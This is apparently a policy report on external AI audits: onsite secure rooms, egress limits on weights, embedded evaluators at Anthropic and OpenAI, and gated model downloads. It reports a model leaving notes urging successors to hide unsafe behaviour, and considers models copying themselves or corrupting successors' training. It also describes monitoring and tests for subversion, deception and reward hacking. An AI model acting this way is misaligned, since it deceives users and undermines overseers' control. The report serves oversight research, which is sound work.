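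Volkov and colleagues propose a much stricter room, the SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), which intelligence agencies use for secret material. Visitors give up their phones and belongings at the door. The room blocks sound and radio signals, staff regularly inspect it for devices left behind, and armed guards protect it. Nobody may carry paper or flash drives in or out. Inside, auditors can work as they wish with full access to the model. This suits white-box analysis, where the auditor often does not know which tool the next step will need.

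Volkov and colleagues believe SCIFs could easily be cost-effective, but they leave the cost analysis for later. They also leave open whether working in one would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten. They suggest placing SCIFs in universities and AI hubs, or borrowing those that universities already have. But a frontier model needs a large cluster of chips. Housing the cluster at the university creates another copy of the weights to guard, while connecting the room to the developer's cluster creates a route for data to leave, which somebody has to control.

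Transluce's published terms mention none of these measures. They also do not list weights, activations or gradients among the things its staff may examine, so there is less reason for such a room.

### Running the analyses

The auditor writes a program on the issued laptop and sends it to the developer's computers, where the model runs. The auditor then reads the results on the screen. The weights and any activations the program records stay on the developer's storage.

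Under this arrangement, the auditor depends on the developer for computing power. OpenAI will pay for the computing power Transluce uses, which removes a large expense. However, chips cannot train the next model while they are running an audit, so the developer has a reason to ration them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if auditors have too few resources or too little access. Mother Jones reports that METR has argued auditors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

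Auditors can also run short of people. The researchers investigating the Hugging Face breach had so much material to read that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. In an ordinary audit, offsite colleagues could have checked more of it, but when the material cannot leave the building, every extra reader needs the developer's approval, a laptop and a desk.

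### Clearing results for removal

At the end of a review, the auditor has notes, scores, charts and draft text to take away. Egress control restricts how much data may leave, what it may contain, or both.

Limits on volume can protect weights because frontier models are so large. Consider a model with one trillion parameters, another word for weights, stored at one byte each:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte (TB) = 8 × 10¹² bits.

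A connection that carries one gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second copies this file in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If everything has to leave through a gateway limited to one gigabyte (GB) a day, the copy takes 1,000 days. An auditor who used the whole allowance every day of a six-week review would leave with 42 GB, about 4% of the model.

The limit has to cover all users together, because ten people with separate allowances of 1 GB a day could remove the whole file in 100 days. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would halve that time, with some loss of quality. The gateway measures only what passes through it, so it would not detect a phone filming the screen, which is one reason to collect phones at the door.

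A volume limit gives much less protection to short secrets. The table compares the weights with a one-page description of a training method, which is about 3,000 bytes. The last row is based on a typing speed of 60 words a minute, or about six bytes a second.

| Way out | Time to remove 1 TB of weights | Time to remove a one-page training method |
|---|---|---|
| Connection of 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | Far less than a second |
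| Gateway with a limit of 1 GB a day | 1,000 days | Within the first day's allowance |
| Gateway with a limit of 1 megabyte (MB) a day | About 2,700 years | Within the first day's allowance |
| Typing out what is on the screen | About 5,300 years | About 8 minutes |

A limit on how much text can leave the site can't block a one-page secret without also blocking the auditor's findings, which are longer. METR and Redwood's full report on the summer pilot ran to 61 pages, so a limit that allowed it would also allow 61 one-page secrets. To catch them, someone who knows what counts as secret has to read everything that leaves. That person normally works for the developer, and so sees unwelcome findings before any outsider does.

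A download limit that is strict for weights may be too loose for transcripts of the model's answers. At about four bytes per token, 1 GB of plain text holds some 250 million tokens. An auditor who took out that much every day could collect enough text to train an imitation of the model long before they had copied the weights. A developer would therefore need a separate, lower limit for transcripts.

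The same limit can be too small for honest auditors' work. If each layer of a model produces 16,384 activations per token, at two bytes each, one GB holds a single layer's activations for about 30,000 tokens, or about 23,000 words. A study of many layers and long transcripts would quickly exceed this, so the auditor would have to finish the analysis onsite and take out only summaries. Colleagues elsewhere could not recheck the raw data.

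### Closing the accounts

When the review ends, the auditor returns the laptops and the developer keeps the logs. The accounts expire so that no one can use a forgotten one later.

A short review also prevents the auditor from checking later fixes. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability they found that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, CNA reports. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the pilot, while the findings describe it as it stood on and before 21 July. Charnock, Williams and colleagues prefer continuous assessments partly because the auditor can then test whether a fix works. In a short review, the auditor should at least ask the developer, before the accounts close, to preserve the checkpoint, the scripts and the raw results. Otherwise nobody can repeat the tests if the developer later disputes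 a finding.

### Inspection rooms in US litigation

American courts have long dealt with a similar problem. In a patent or copyright case, one company may need to study a competitor's source code to prove its claim, and neither side trusts the other.

The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, has a model protective order, a template for handling confidential evidence in patent cases. Under this order, the owner puts its source code on a secured computer with no connection to the internet or other computers, in a secured room that is often at its lawyers' office. The other side's lawyers and experts can read and search the code there during business hours, but they may not copy any of it onto a device. They can request paper copies of limited portions for court filings, expert reports or trial, and they must record who has inspected the code.

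The order also requires that the owner be told in advance which outside experts will see the code. The owner may object, and a judge decides if the parties cannot agree. The owner may watch the visitors, but only to make sure that nobody records, copies or transmits the code without permission. A voluntary AI audit has no judge, so the developer decides who the reviewers are and how they are supervised, unless the contract provides otherwise.

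OpenAI has hosted such inspections as a defendant. In 2024 it agreed on a procedure with authors who were suing it in California for training models on their books. The authors' representatives could examine training data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access. They had to show identification, sign a log and leave phones and cameras outside. They could take notes but not copy training data into them.

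A parallel case in New York shows a risk in working on the other side's machines. *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* were suing OpenAI for copying their articles, and searched its training data on virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 their lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, and that OpenAI engineers had then erased the results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or original file names, so the lawyers could not use it to show where the newspapers' articles had gone. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI replied that a settings change the newspapers had requested caused the problem, and denied that any files were lost.

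The two sides disagreed about the cause, but the newspapers had to redo work. An onsite auditor faces the same risk because its working papers are stored on the developer's machines. It could ask for a backup that the developer cannot alter, perhaps held by a third party that both trust.

Inspection rooms suit people who need to read. A single disconnected computer can display source code, but it cannot run a frontier model.

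### Restricted research data centres

Statistical agencies have built secure rooms where outsiders can run calculations. The US Census Bureau, with universities and other federal agencies, operates more than 30 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. Approved researchers use them to analyse records of individual people and businesses that the law forbids the agencies to publish.

The Census Bureau's procedure for giving researchers access to its data resembles an onsite audit. A researcher first submits a proposal that explains the question and the data it requires. The bureau then checks the researcher's background, takes fingerprints and requires an oath to protect the data for life. Breaking the oath can lead to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. The researcher works in a research centre at a terminal that stores nothing, while the data and programs stay on the bureau's central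 servers.

To take a result out, the researcher submits it for review and explains how the figures were produced. The reviewers refuse figures that rest on too few people or firms. They also have to consider what the researcher has already taken out. Suppose one table gives the total payroll of 12 firms as $60 million, and a later one gives $52 million for the same firms minus one. Neither table reveals any single firm's payroll, but subtraction shows that the missing firm paid $8 million. An auditor's results can combine in the same way, so a developer that checks each file separately can miss a leak. Two scores, for example, were enough to reconstruct the toy model described earlier.

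When the Census Bureau checks a study's results for confidential data, it usually has no stake in what the study concludes. This is the main difference from an AI audit, where a developer that clears the results for its own model has a motive to suppress them. A university that hosted a secure room could review the results instead, but the developer would first have to tell it which facts are secret.

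Approval to use these centres often takes months, and many researchers have had to travel to one. The research data centre of Germany's Institute for Employment Research lets researchers avoid the trip by writing programs using artificial test data and sending them in. The centre runs the programs on the real data and checks the results before returning them. This works for planned calculations, but an auditor probing a model has to see each answer before choosing the next test.

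### Weaknesses that remain

An auditor working on the developer's machines cannot keep its tests private, because the logs used to detect theft also record which prompts the auditor tried and which ones it kept returning to. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The model would then do better on the next audit without being any safer.

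The auditor can hold back some tests for a later visit. It can also ask for the rule used in litigation, under which observers may look only for copying. That rule is harder to apply to computer logs than to a person watching through a window, because the same log entries show both theft and test strategy. The developer could restrict the logs to its security staff and keep them from the team that trains the model, but an outsider would find it hard to confirm this.

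Requiring auditors to be onsite also limits who can do the work. In Apollo Research's pilot (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), six people will work within OpenAI for four months. A small organisation may not be able to spare six people, and an academic with teaching duties or a specialist without a US visa may be unable to go. Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept that embedded auditors could in theory work remotely, with access like a remote employee's. They still favour onsite work because they expect it to bring more context, quicker contact with staff and stronger controls on sensitive systems.

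A search at the door cannot detect what a person remembers. A terabyte of weights is too much to memorise, but anyone could remember that a developer trains its models in a certain order or on a certain kind of data. Confidentiality agreements and cooling-off periods discourage people from passing this on, but if someone does, the developer may struggle to prove that a competitor did not think of the idea itself. The surest protection is to leave the training method out of the audit's scope, though the auditor then cannot say whether the method is safe.

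## Auditors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two promises in September 2026 led to most of the onsite audits that AI companies have since announced. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Mowshowitz records that Altman responded on 12 September with the same pledge for OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio reports that Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access" to internal systems after details of the Hugging Face breach had shaken the field.

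Working out the terms took about two months. On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Four days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas for outside auditors to examine and seven principles for their work. One of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before auditors publish them. METR published its own proposals in October. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI named its four auditors on 16 November.

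### What "employee-level access" means

No industry standard defines "employee-level" access, which companies, auditors and journalists also call "employee-like" or "employee-equivalent" without any evident difference in meaning. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives the fullest description from a developer. Embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's", so they could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic expected the evaluators to check whether it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. It also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what information they should receive.

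This doesn't specify which kind of employee the company means. A payroll clerk, for example, has an employee's access but learns nothing about training runs. METR's standard, the access of an employee who studies similar questions, is better. According to Mother Jones, METR included access to the models' training code and the company's simulation tools in that standard.

On that basis, an auditor has employee-level access if it can use the systems, read the information and talk to the people that an employee studying the same risks could, without special permission each time. Five practical tests follow from this:

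- The auditor can work with the company's code, tools and models, including models still in training.
- It can read the internal messaging system, where staff often discuss a problem before anyone writes a report about it.
- It can talk to any member of staff who is willing, whether or not the company has approved that person in advance.
- It can follow a question beyond the scope agreed at the start.
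- It stays long enough to follow a model from training into use.

Not every employee would pass all five. Large companies often restrict their most valuable secrets to small groups, and managers decide what their staff work on. Employee-level access also doesn't guarantee the right to publish, since ordinary employees can't publish what they learn at work.

Auditors want this much access mainly because some of the worst risks may arise long before release. Apollo Research argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also start running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or corrupt the training of its successor. Other risks depend more on the company than on the model. An auditor can't use an API to test, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every place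 it runs AI agents, or how staff respond to an alarm.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was the first of these engagements to show what outsiders can do onsite under time pressure. Two METR staff and one researcher from another AI safety non-profit worked onsite over six days, for a total of 18 person-days if all three attended every day. METR published the results on 26 August, the month after the breach, and its *Featured Research* lists them as a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

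According to Mother Jones, the researchers acknowledged in their report that the AI agents that did much of their reading have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt's complaint that the agents left out key details points to the method's most serious weakness. A person can check a claim by opening the transcript the agent cites, but will not know to look for an event the agent never mentioned. Findings about what OpenAI's agents did are therefore more reliable than any conclusion that they did nothing else.

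More people or more time would have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Greenblatt also admitted that researchers lack good ways to understand and oversee what many AI agents are doing when they work together. OpenAI's own employees would have faced this difficulty too, though they had far more time and access.

The researchers had much less access than an employee would. They could not query the main model, and they needed a new invitation each time their allotted days ran out. They did have a technical contact, Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety at OpenAI. Published accounts do not show whether they could read internal messages or approach other staff freely.

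Even so, the visits gave the public an account of the incident from people outside OpenAI, when the company could have investigated itself and published only its own version. The case supports onsite work after an incident, but also shows that a visit of a few days suits a narrow question about a known event. It would be a poor way to search for problems that nobody has noticed.

METR has also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and published results in March and October 2026.

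### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts outside auditors into three tiers, with more access at each step.

Auditors in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. NDTV reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

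The second tier gives auditors more information and the right to publish without approval. The third adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights, and METR is the only auditor in it so far.

Anthropic has not publicly placed Accenture in a tier. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the partnership's work, which includes testing Anthropic's models and safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. This is far more than safety non-profits usually have, but the partnership is at an early stage. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

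#### METR's six-person team

Anthropic says the six METR researchers' access to internal tools is comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which is close to the standard METR proposed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned AI.

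Press reports disagree about the limits on METR's access. NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture "will remain off limits" to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News report only that Anthropic may remove these three categories from METR's publications.

The difference affects what METR can conclude. If METR can see the architecture but not publish it, it can still take the architecture into account and tell readers how confident it is, but it can't account for an architecture it hasn't seen, however freely it can publish.

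Anthropic's own wording fairly clearly supports the stricter reading. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) quotes the company's post at greater length than the other reports and separates two rules. The first lets staff share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, privileged information and details of model architecture. METR therefore has no access to those three categories. The second lets Anthropic require redactions in what METR publishes, within narrow categories defined in advance. CNA and UA.News appear to have merged the two rules.

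These exclusions probably matter more for some questions than for others. METR can investigate how Anthropic uses AI agents inside the company without reading customers' conversations, but verifying a claim about how customers misuse the models would be harder. Not knowing the full architecture could matter when METR assesses whether a model's written reasoning is a good guide to what the model is doing, because the answer may depend on how much computation happens outside the text. An employee working on risk might not see customer data or the full architecture either, so the exclusions alone do not mean that METR has less access than such an employee.

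METR's arrangement meets most of the five tests on the available evidence. The team has internal tools comparable to those of the relevant employees, and no report mentions a list of approved staff or an end date. The arrangement covers a broad range of subjects, including Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. The team probably has access to internal messaging, since risk staff presumably use it, but the published accounts do not specifically mention this access.

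Most of this information comes from Anthropic, which is one reason for caution. METR confirmed through NDTV only that its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. That report will be better evidence than the announcement of how the arrangement works in practice. Staff may also be less willing to talk to an outsider than the company's encouragement suggests.

METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings, dated 20 October, and one on the risks of automated research and development, dated 5 November. METR calls both external reviews and produced similar ones before it had desks at Anthropic, so it is unclear whether these are the embedded team's first results.

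#### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the company, pointing out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. METR's six people have to read internal reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results while also designing their own tests. Krell expects that keeping up will take most of their capacity and that some things will go unreviewed.

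Krell still preferred the arrangement to none, and he would judge Anthropic by whether it adds auditors as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week and hoped other companies would copy it. Neither man gave evidence of how many auditors a frontier developer needs, and nobody seems to know. But the Hugging Face investigation supports Krell's concern, because three researchers could not read the records of a single incident without help.

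### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI says it gives its auditors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", ITPro reports. The first assessments focus on whether models in training and internal use behave as intended, and on the safeguards around them. Each auditor covers a different subject under its own terms.

#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research's pilot involves six people for four months, or roughly 500 working days if they work full time, almost 30 times what the Hugging Face investigators had. Apollo will look for subversion, which is any attempt by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. In a possible example from OpenAI's own research, GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo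 researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence in order to continue safely:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests find no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

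The pilot tests all four at OpenAI. To test the first, Apollo can compare what a model did in training with the reward it received, the score that determines which behaviour training reinforces. High rewards for attempts that got round a safeguard would count against the claim. To test the second, Apollo can send its own prompts to checkpoints from different stages of training and see when the behaviour appears. The third requires records from internal use, and the fourth requires the model's written reasoning and access to the monitoring systems that are supposed to flag it.

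The claims also depend on each other. Suppose Apollo finds no subversion in the records of internal use. This is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught any subversion, which is the fourth claim.

OpenAI has agreed to provide much of this evidence. For the first stage, Apollo will get selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, and behaviour that the monitoring has flagged. UA.News reports that Apollo will also get relevant code, and training results with the model's reasoning where it is available. The access covers only agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may also withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because providing it is technically infeasible, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

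These limits matter most for the claim that a model never attempted subversion. A single case would disprove it, and that case could have occurred in a period the agreement doesn't cover. Apollo could still make the weaker claim that it found no attempts in the records it examined.

Apollo therefore has broad access to evidence about a few models, but not an employee's access to the company. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. Apollo had argued for employee-equivalent access in September and, according to UA.News, called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

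#### METR

METR's work at OpenAI is much narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that earned a high score. METR can query checkpoints from this run, read the records of the model's attempts and see what the monitoring flagged. Within those limits, it sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more.

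METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example. A large training run is a sensible place to look, because misbehaviour may appear there that the company's own tests missed. But examining one run can't show how OpenAI handles warnings across the company, or whether its other models have the same faults.

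OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed to another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. They expect it to be broader than the one they completed in the summer but have not settled its scope. OpenAI's description does not include the number of people involved in either assessment or its length.

#### Transluce

Transluce staff will spend six weeks onsite at OpenAI from early December, mainly reviewing how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Their findings could affect how much people should trust OpenAI's own safety results, since a model can easily pass a weak test.

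Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and can read their raw chains of thought. It can also review selected internal tests, documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments, and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. The transcripts may be especially useful. If they contain deceptive behaviour that a test failed to flag, Transluce can demonstrate a weakness in the test without having to provoke the behaviour.

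Transluce itself wrote that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, though its terms are not final. The assessment would cover more models and include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, which the pilot leaves out. That information matters because a company can run excellent tests and then ignore the results.

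#### Goodfire

Goodfire, an interpretability company, will place researchers inside OpenAI to analyse the internals of its models. They will use Goodfire's own software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct it. Of the four engagements, this seems the closest to white-box access, because such work ordinarily requires a model's activations. Mother Jones complains that Goodfire's terms are the vaguest, with only a promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems.

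OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve the models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair. Goodfire may make the models safer and show other auditors what interpretability tools can do on a frontier model, but a company that helps correct a model is poorly placed to judge it independently.

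### The engagements side by side

The table leaves out SecureBio and Accenture, because Anthropic has not published onsite terms for either.

| Engagement | People | Time | Models and data | Internal messaging | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | 3 | 6 days over three visits | Records of the incident; no queries to the main model | Not reported | A technical contact; other terms not reported |
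| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Under way by 15 October; no end date reported | Internal tools comparable to those of risk staff; no customer data, privileged information or architecture | Not specified, but likely | As with a colleague; no approved list reported |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | No | Staff OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others |
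| METR at OpenAI | Not published | Not published | Checkpoints, records of attempts and monitoring records from one training run | No | Not described |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not published | 6 weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | No | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not published | Not published | Internal models and systems; details not published | No | OpenAI researchers are its main audience; terms not published |

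On this evidence, only METR's team at Anthropic plausibly has employee-level access. The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI because Apollo and Transluce have published their restrictions in detail, while METR has not yet described its terms at Anthropic. Anthropic has also given this access to only one organisation, and SecureBio still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

### The dispute over OpenAI's pledge

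Critics mostly accept that the four assessments are worth doing, but complain that Altman promised something else. Mowshowitz was pleased with OpenAI's choice of auditors. He noted, however, that OpenAI's announcement cited its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He also quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who found METR's task extremely narrow but still considered the four projects reasonable collaborations.

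Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the auditors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said only two seem able to talk to employees. She probably meant Apollo and Transluce, since OpenAI's descriptions of their work mention researchers who can provide context. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell auditors what they are missing.

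Without messages or free conversation, auditors depend on the company to tell them which documents to request. Transluce can ask for an internal test only if it learns the test exists.

OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether the firings were justified, but expects them to discourage other employees from talking to auditors. All three researchers consider the November terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. Korbak, one of the three, wrote that embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors get the same access as an employee, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

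The subjects OpenAI chose also leave a gap. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Anthropic had named in September as one of the main purposes of embedded evaluation. Giving the four auditors better access would not fix this unless at least one of them was also asked to check it.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, wrote that auditors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that auditors can ask to speak to unapproved staff, and that it has a process for giving them official statements about things they have learned informally.

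The reply is a reasonable defence of the pilots. Outside auditors ordinarily received less a few months earlier than the unreleased models, training records and raw reasoning provided here, and the planned follow-up with Transluce suggests that OpenAI intends to go further. OpenAI also has reason to be careful about sharing its Slack messages. A large company's messages contain legal advice, personal matters and trade secrets unrelated to safety, and California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control. A search tool that excluded legal and personnel channels might meet some of these concerns while giving auditors far more access than they have now.

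But the reply does not show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Although borderline cases are hard to judge without an agreed standard, this is not one of them, because Transluce, which negotiated the terms, rejects the description. OpenAI could settle the matter by announcing when it intends to provide employee-like access, or by explaining why it no longer plans to.

### Google, Meta and xAI

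No comparable onsite arrangement at Google, Meta or xAI appears to be public. All three signed the White House accord, which commits them to use independent auditors but not to host them onsite.

In February and March 2026, Google and Meta showed outsiders unreleased systems by joining Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. xAI did not take part, though it has given METR access for other work.

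## How a gated download works

Developers have shared language models through gated downloads since at least 2019. But no frontier developer appears to have publicly reported giving the weights of a current closed model to an independent auditor. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 do not mention sending weights out. The best evidence on how such a download would work comes from smaller or more specialised models, which developers mostly shared with academic researchers.

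### Earlier gated releases

The closest precedent is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in four sizes over nine months. OpenAI held back the largest version, with about 1.5 billion weights, for fear that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how four institutions studied the model in the meantime. Cornell University tested whether readers believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute explored how terrorists could use it. The University of Oregon measured its biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect its text after fine-tuning. OpenAI gave each partner the model itself, a secure interface for generating text from it, or both.

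This was much like a modern audit before release. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72% of one group of readers in the Cornell study found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. OpenAI said such findings would affect its decision on the largest version, which it released that November. But the gate could only delay others from getting such a model. By August, OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

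Meta gated much larger models. In May 2022 it offered OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry who applied for it. In February 2023 it did the same with the first LLaMA models, but somebody leaked them within about a week. Both licences prohibited commercial use.

Google DeepMind gates the weights of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of biological molecules. It released the model's code and weights in November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Anyone can download the code, but researchers have to request the weights. Hugging Face lets anyone who uploads a model to its site gate it.

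### Applying and passing the checks

A gated download usually begins with a form. The one for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* asks for the applicant's name, country, work email address and Google account, and the name, country and website of a non-commercial organisation they belong to. Google decides at its sole discretion whether to grant access, and aims to reply within two or three business days. Boston University, which guides its staff and students through the process, reports waits of a few hours to a few days.

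Some gates only record who downloads the model. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the site's default setting gives any user access as soon as they share their personal information. The model's owner can add questions, such as the user's company and country, and a checkbox promising non-commercial use. This kind of gate does not stop someone who gives a false name, but it gives the owner a list of recipients and evidence that each accepted the terms, which helps if the owner later needs to warn users or take someone to court.

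Owners who want to vet recipients can switch to manual approval. Hugging Face explains that they then accept or reject each request, and that a rejected user cannot ask again. The site approves individuals rather than organisations, so each member of an audit team would need to apply.

Manual approval doesn't guarantee careful or consistent vetting. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user describes getting one of Meta's models from Meta's own site after being refused the same model on Hugging Face. In *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, an independent researcher asks for a review after being refused Meta's image model SAM 3.1, which they wanted to use to label pictures of materials. These are individual complaints, and Meta may have had reasons it did not give. But a gate that relies on institutional affiliation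 will tend to favour established universities over small or new auditors.

None of these forms includes questions about the recipient's computers. That is reasonable for AlphaFold 3, but for a frontier model the auditor's security would matter as much as its honesty, because a thief can target the least protected copy. A developer would need to screen the auditor's staff, as it would for onsite work, and also inspect the auditor's machines and network before sending anything.

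### Agreeing the terms

A research licence offers every applicant the same terms to accept or decline. A contract with one auditor sets out what that auditor may do, and both sides can negotiate it. The table compares an example of each. The contract is OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues summarise it. The licence is Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), which covers a model that predicts how DNA sequences regulate genes.

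| Term | GPT-2 contract | AlphaGenome licence |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Internal research uses listed separately for each partner | Non-commercial use by individuals and non-commercial organisations; journalism |
| Passing on the weights | Forbidden without permission | Allowed with the licence attached; private recipients must be non-commercial |
| Reports to the developer | An update every four weeks and a written report at the end | None |
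| Publication | Manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before submission; OpenAI may refuse approval only on safety grounds | No prior approval; published outputs must carry a notice of the terms |
| Liability | Unlimited for the partner; "significantly limited" for OpenAI | User covers legal claims by others arising from its breach or unlawful use; Google pays at most $500 in total |
| End of access | End of the evaluation period, 30 days' notice by either side, or a serious breach left uncorrected for 30 days | Google may end access at any time |

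A standard research licence could prevent an audit. The AlphaGenome terms exclude commercial organisations, so if a frontier developer copied them, a consultancy such as Accenture could not receive the model. The terms also forbid "attempting to override or circumvent safety filters", which an auditor does to find out whether the filters work. Their ban on reverse engineering might also cover interpretability research, unless another clause or the law allowed it. These restrictions probably do little harm to biologists, who only want to use AlphaGenome.

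An audit contract would need to explicitly permit fine-tuning, analysis of the model's internals and attacks on its safeguards. It should also keep the terms unchanged for the length of the audit. Google can change the AlphaGenome terms, usually with 14 days' notice, and a user who disagrees must stop using the model immediately. Under such terms, an auditor could lose the right to continue just after finding something that embarrasses the model's owner.

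Liability is harder to settle. Unlimited liability gives an auditor a strong reason to be careful, but a non-profit could not pay for the loss of a frontier model, and the threat of bankruptcy may keep good auditors away. Capping liability at an amount the auditor can insure seems more useful to both sides. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues say that OpenAI's agreements took extensive negotiation even in 2019, when the model was tiny by current standards. OpenAI published a generic version of the agreement for other organisations to start from.

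### Sending and storing the files

Once the parties have agreed, the developer sends a download link. Boston University's users get the link by email and download the AlphaFold 3 weights from Google Drive as a single file of about one gigabyte. At one byte per weight, the one-trillion-parameter model considered earlier would be about a thousand times larger.

Weights are useless without a program that runs them, so a frontier developer would also have to supply code or a detailed description of the model's structure. A download therefore reveals more than some onsite work. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, cannot see the models' architecture, which anyone with a working copy of a model has to know. Casper and colleagues suggest that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose a significant security risk. An auditor could study that subset but could not run the whole model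 with it.

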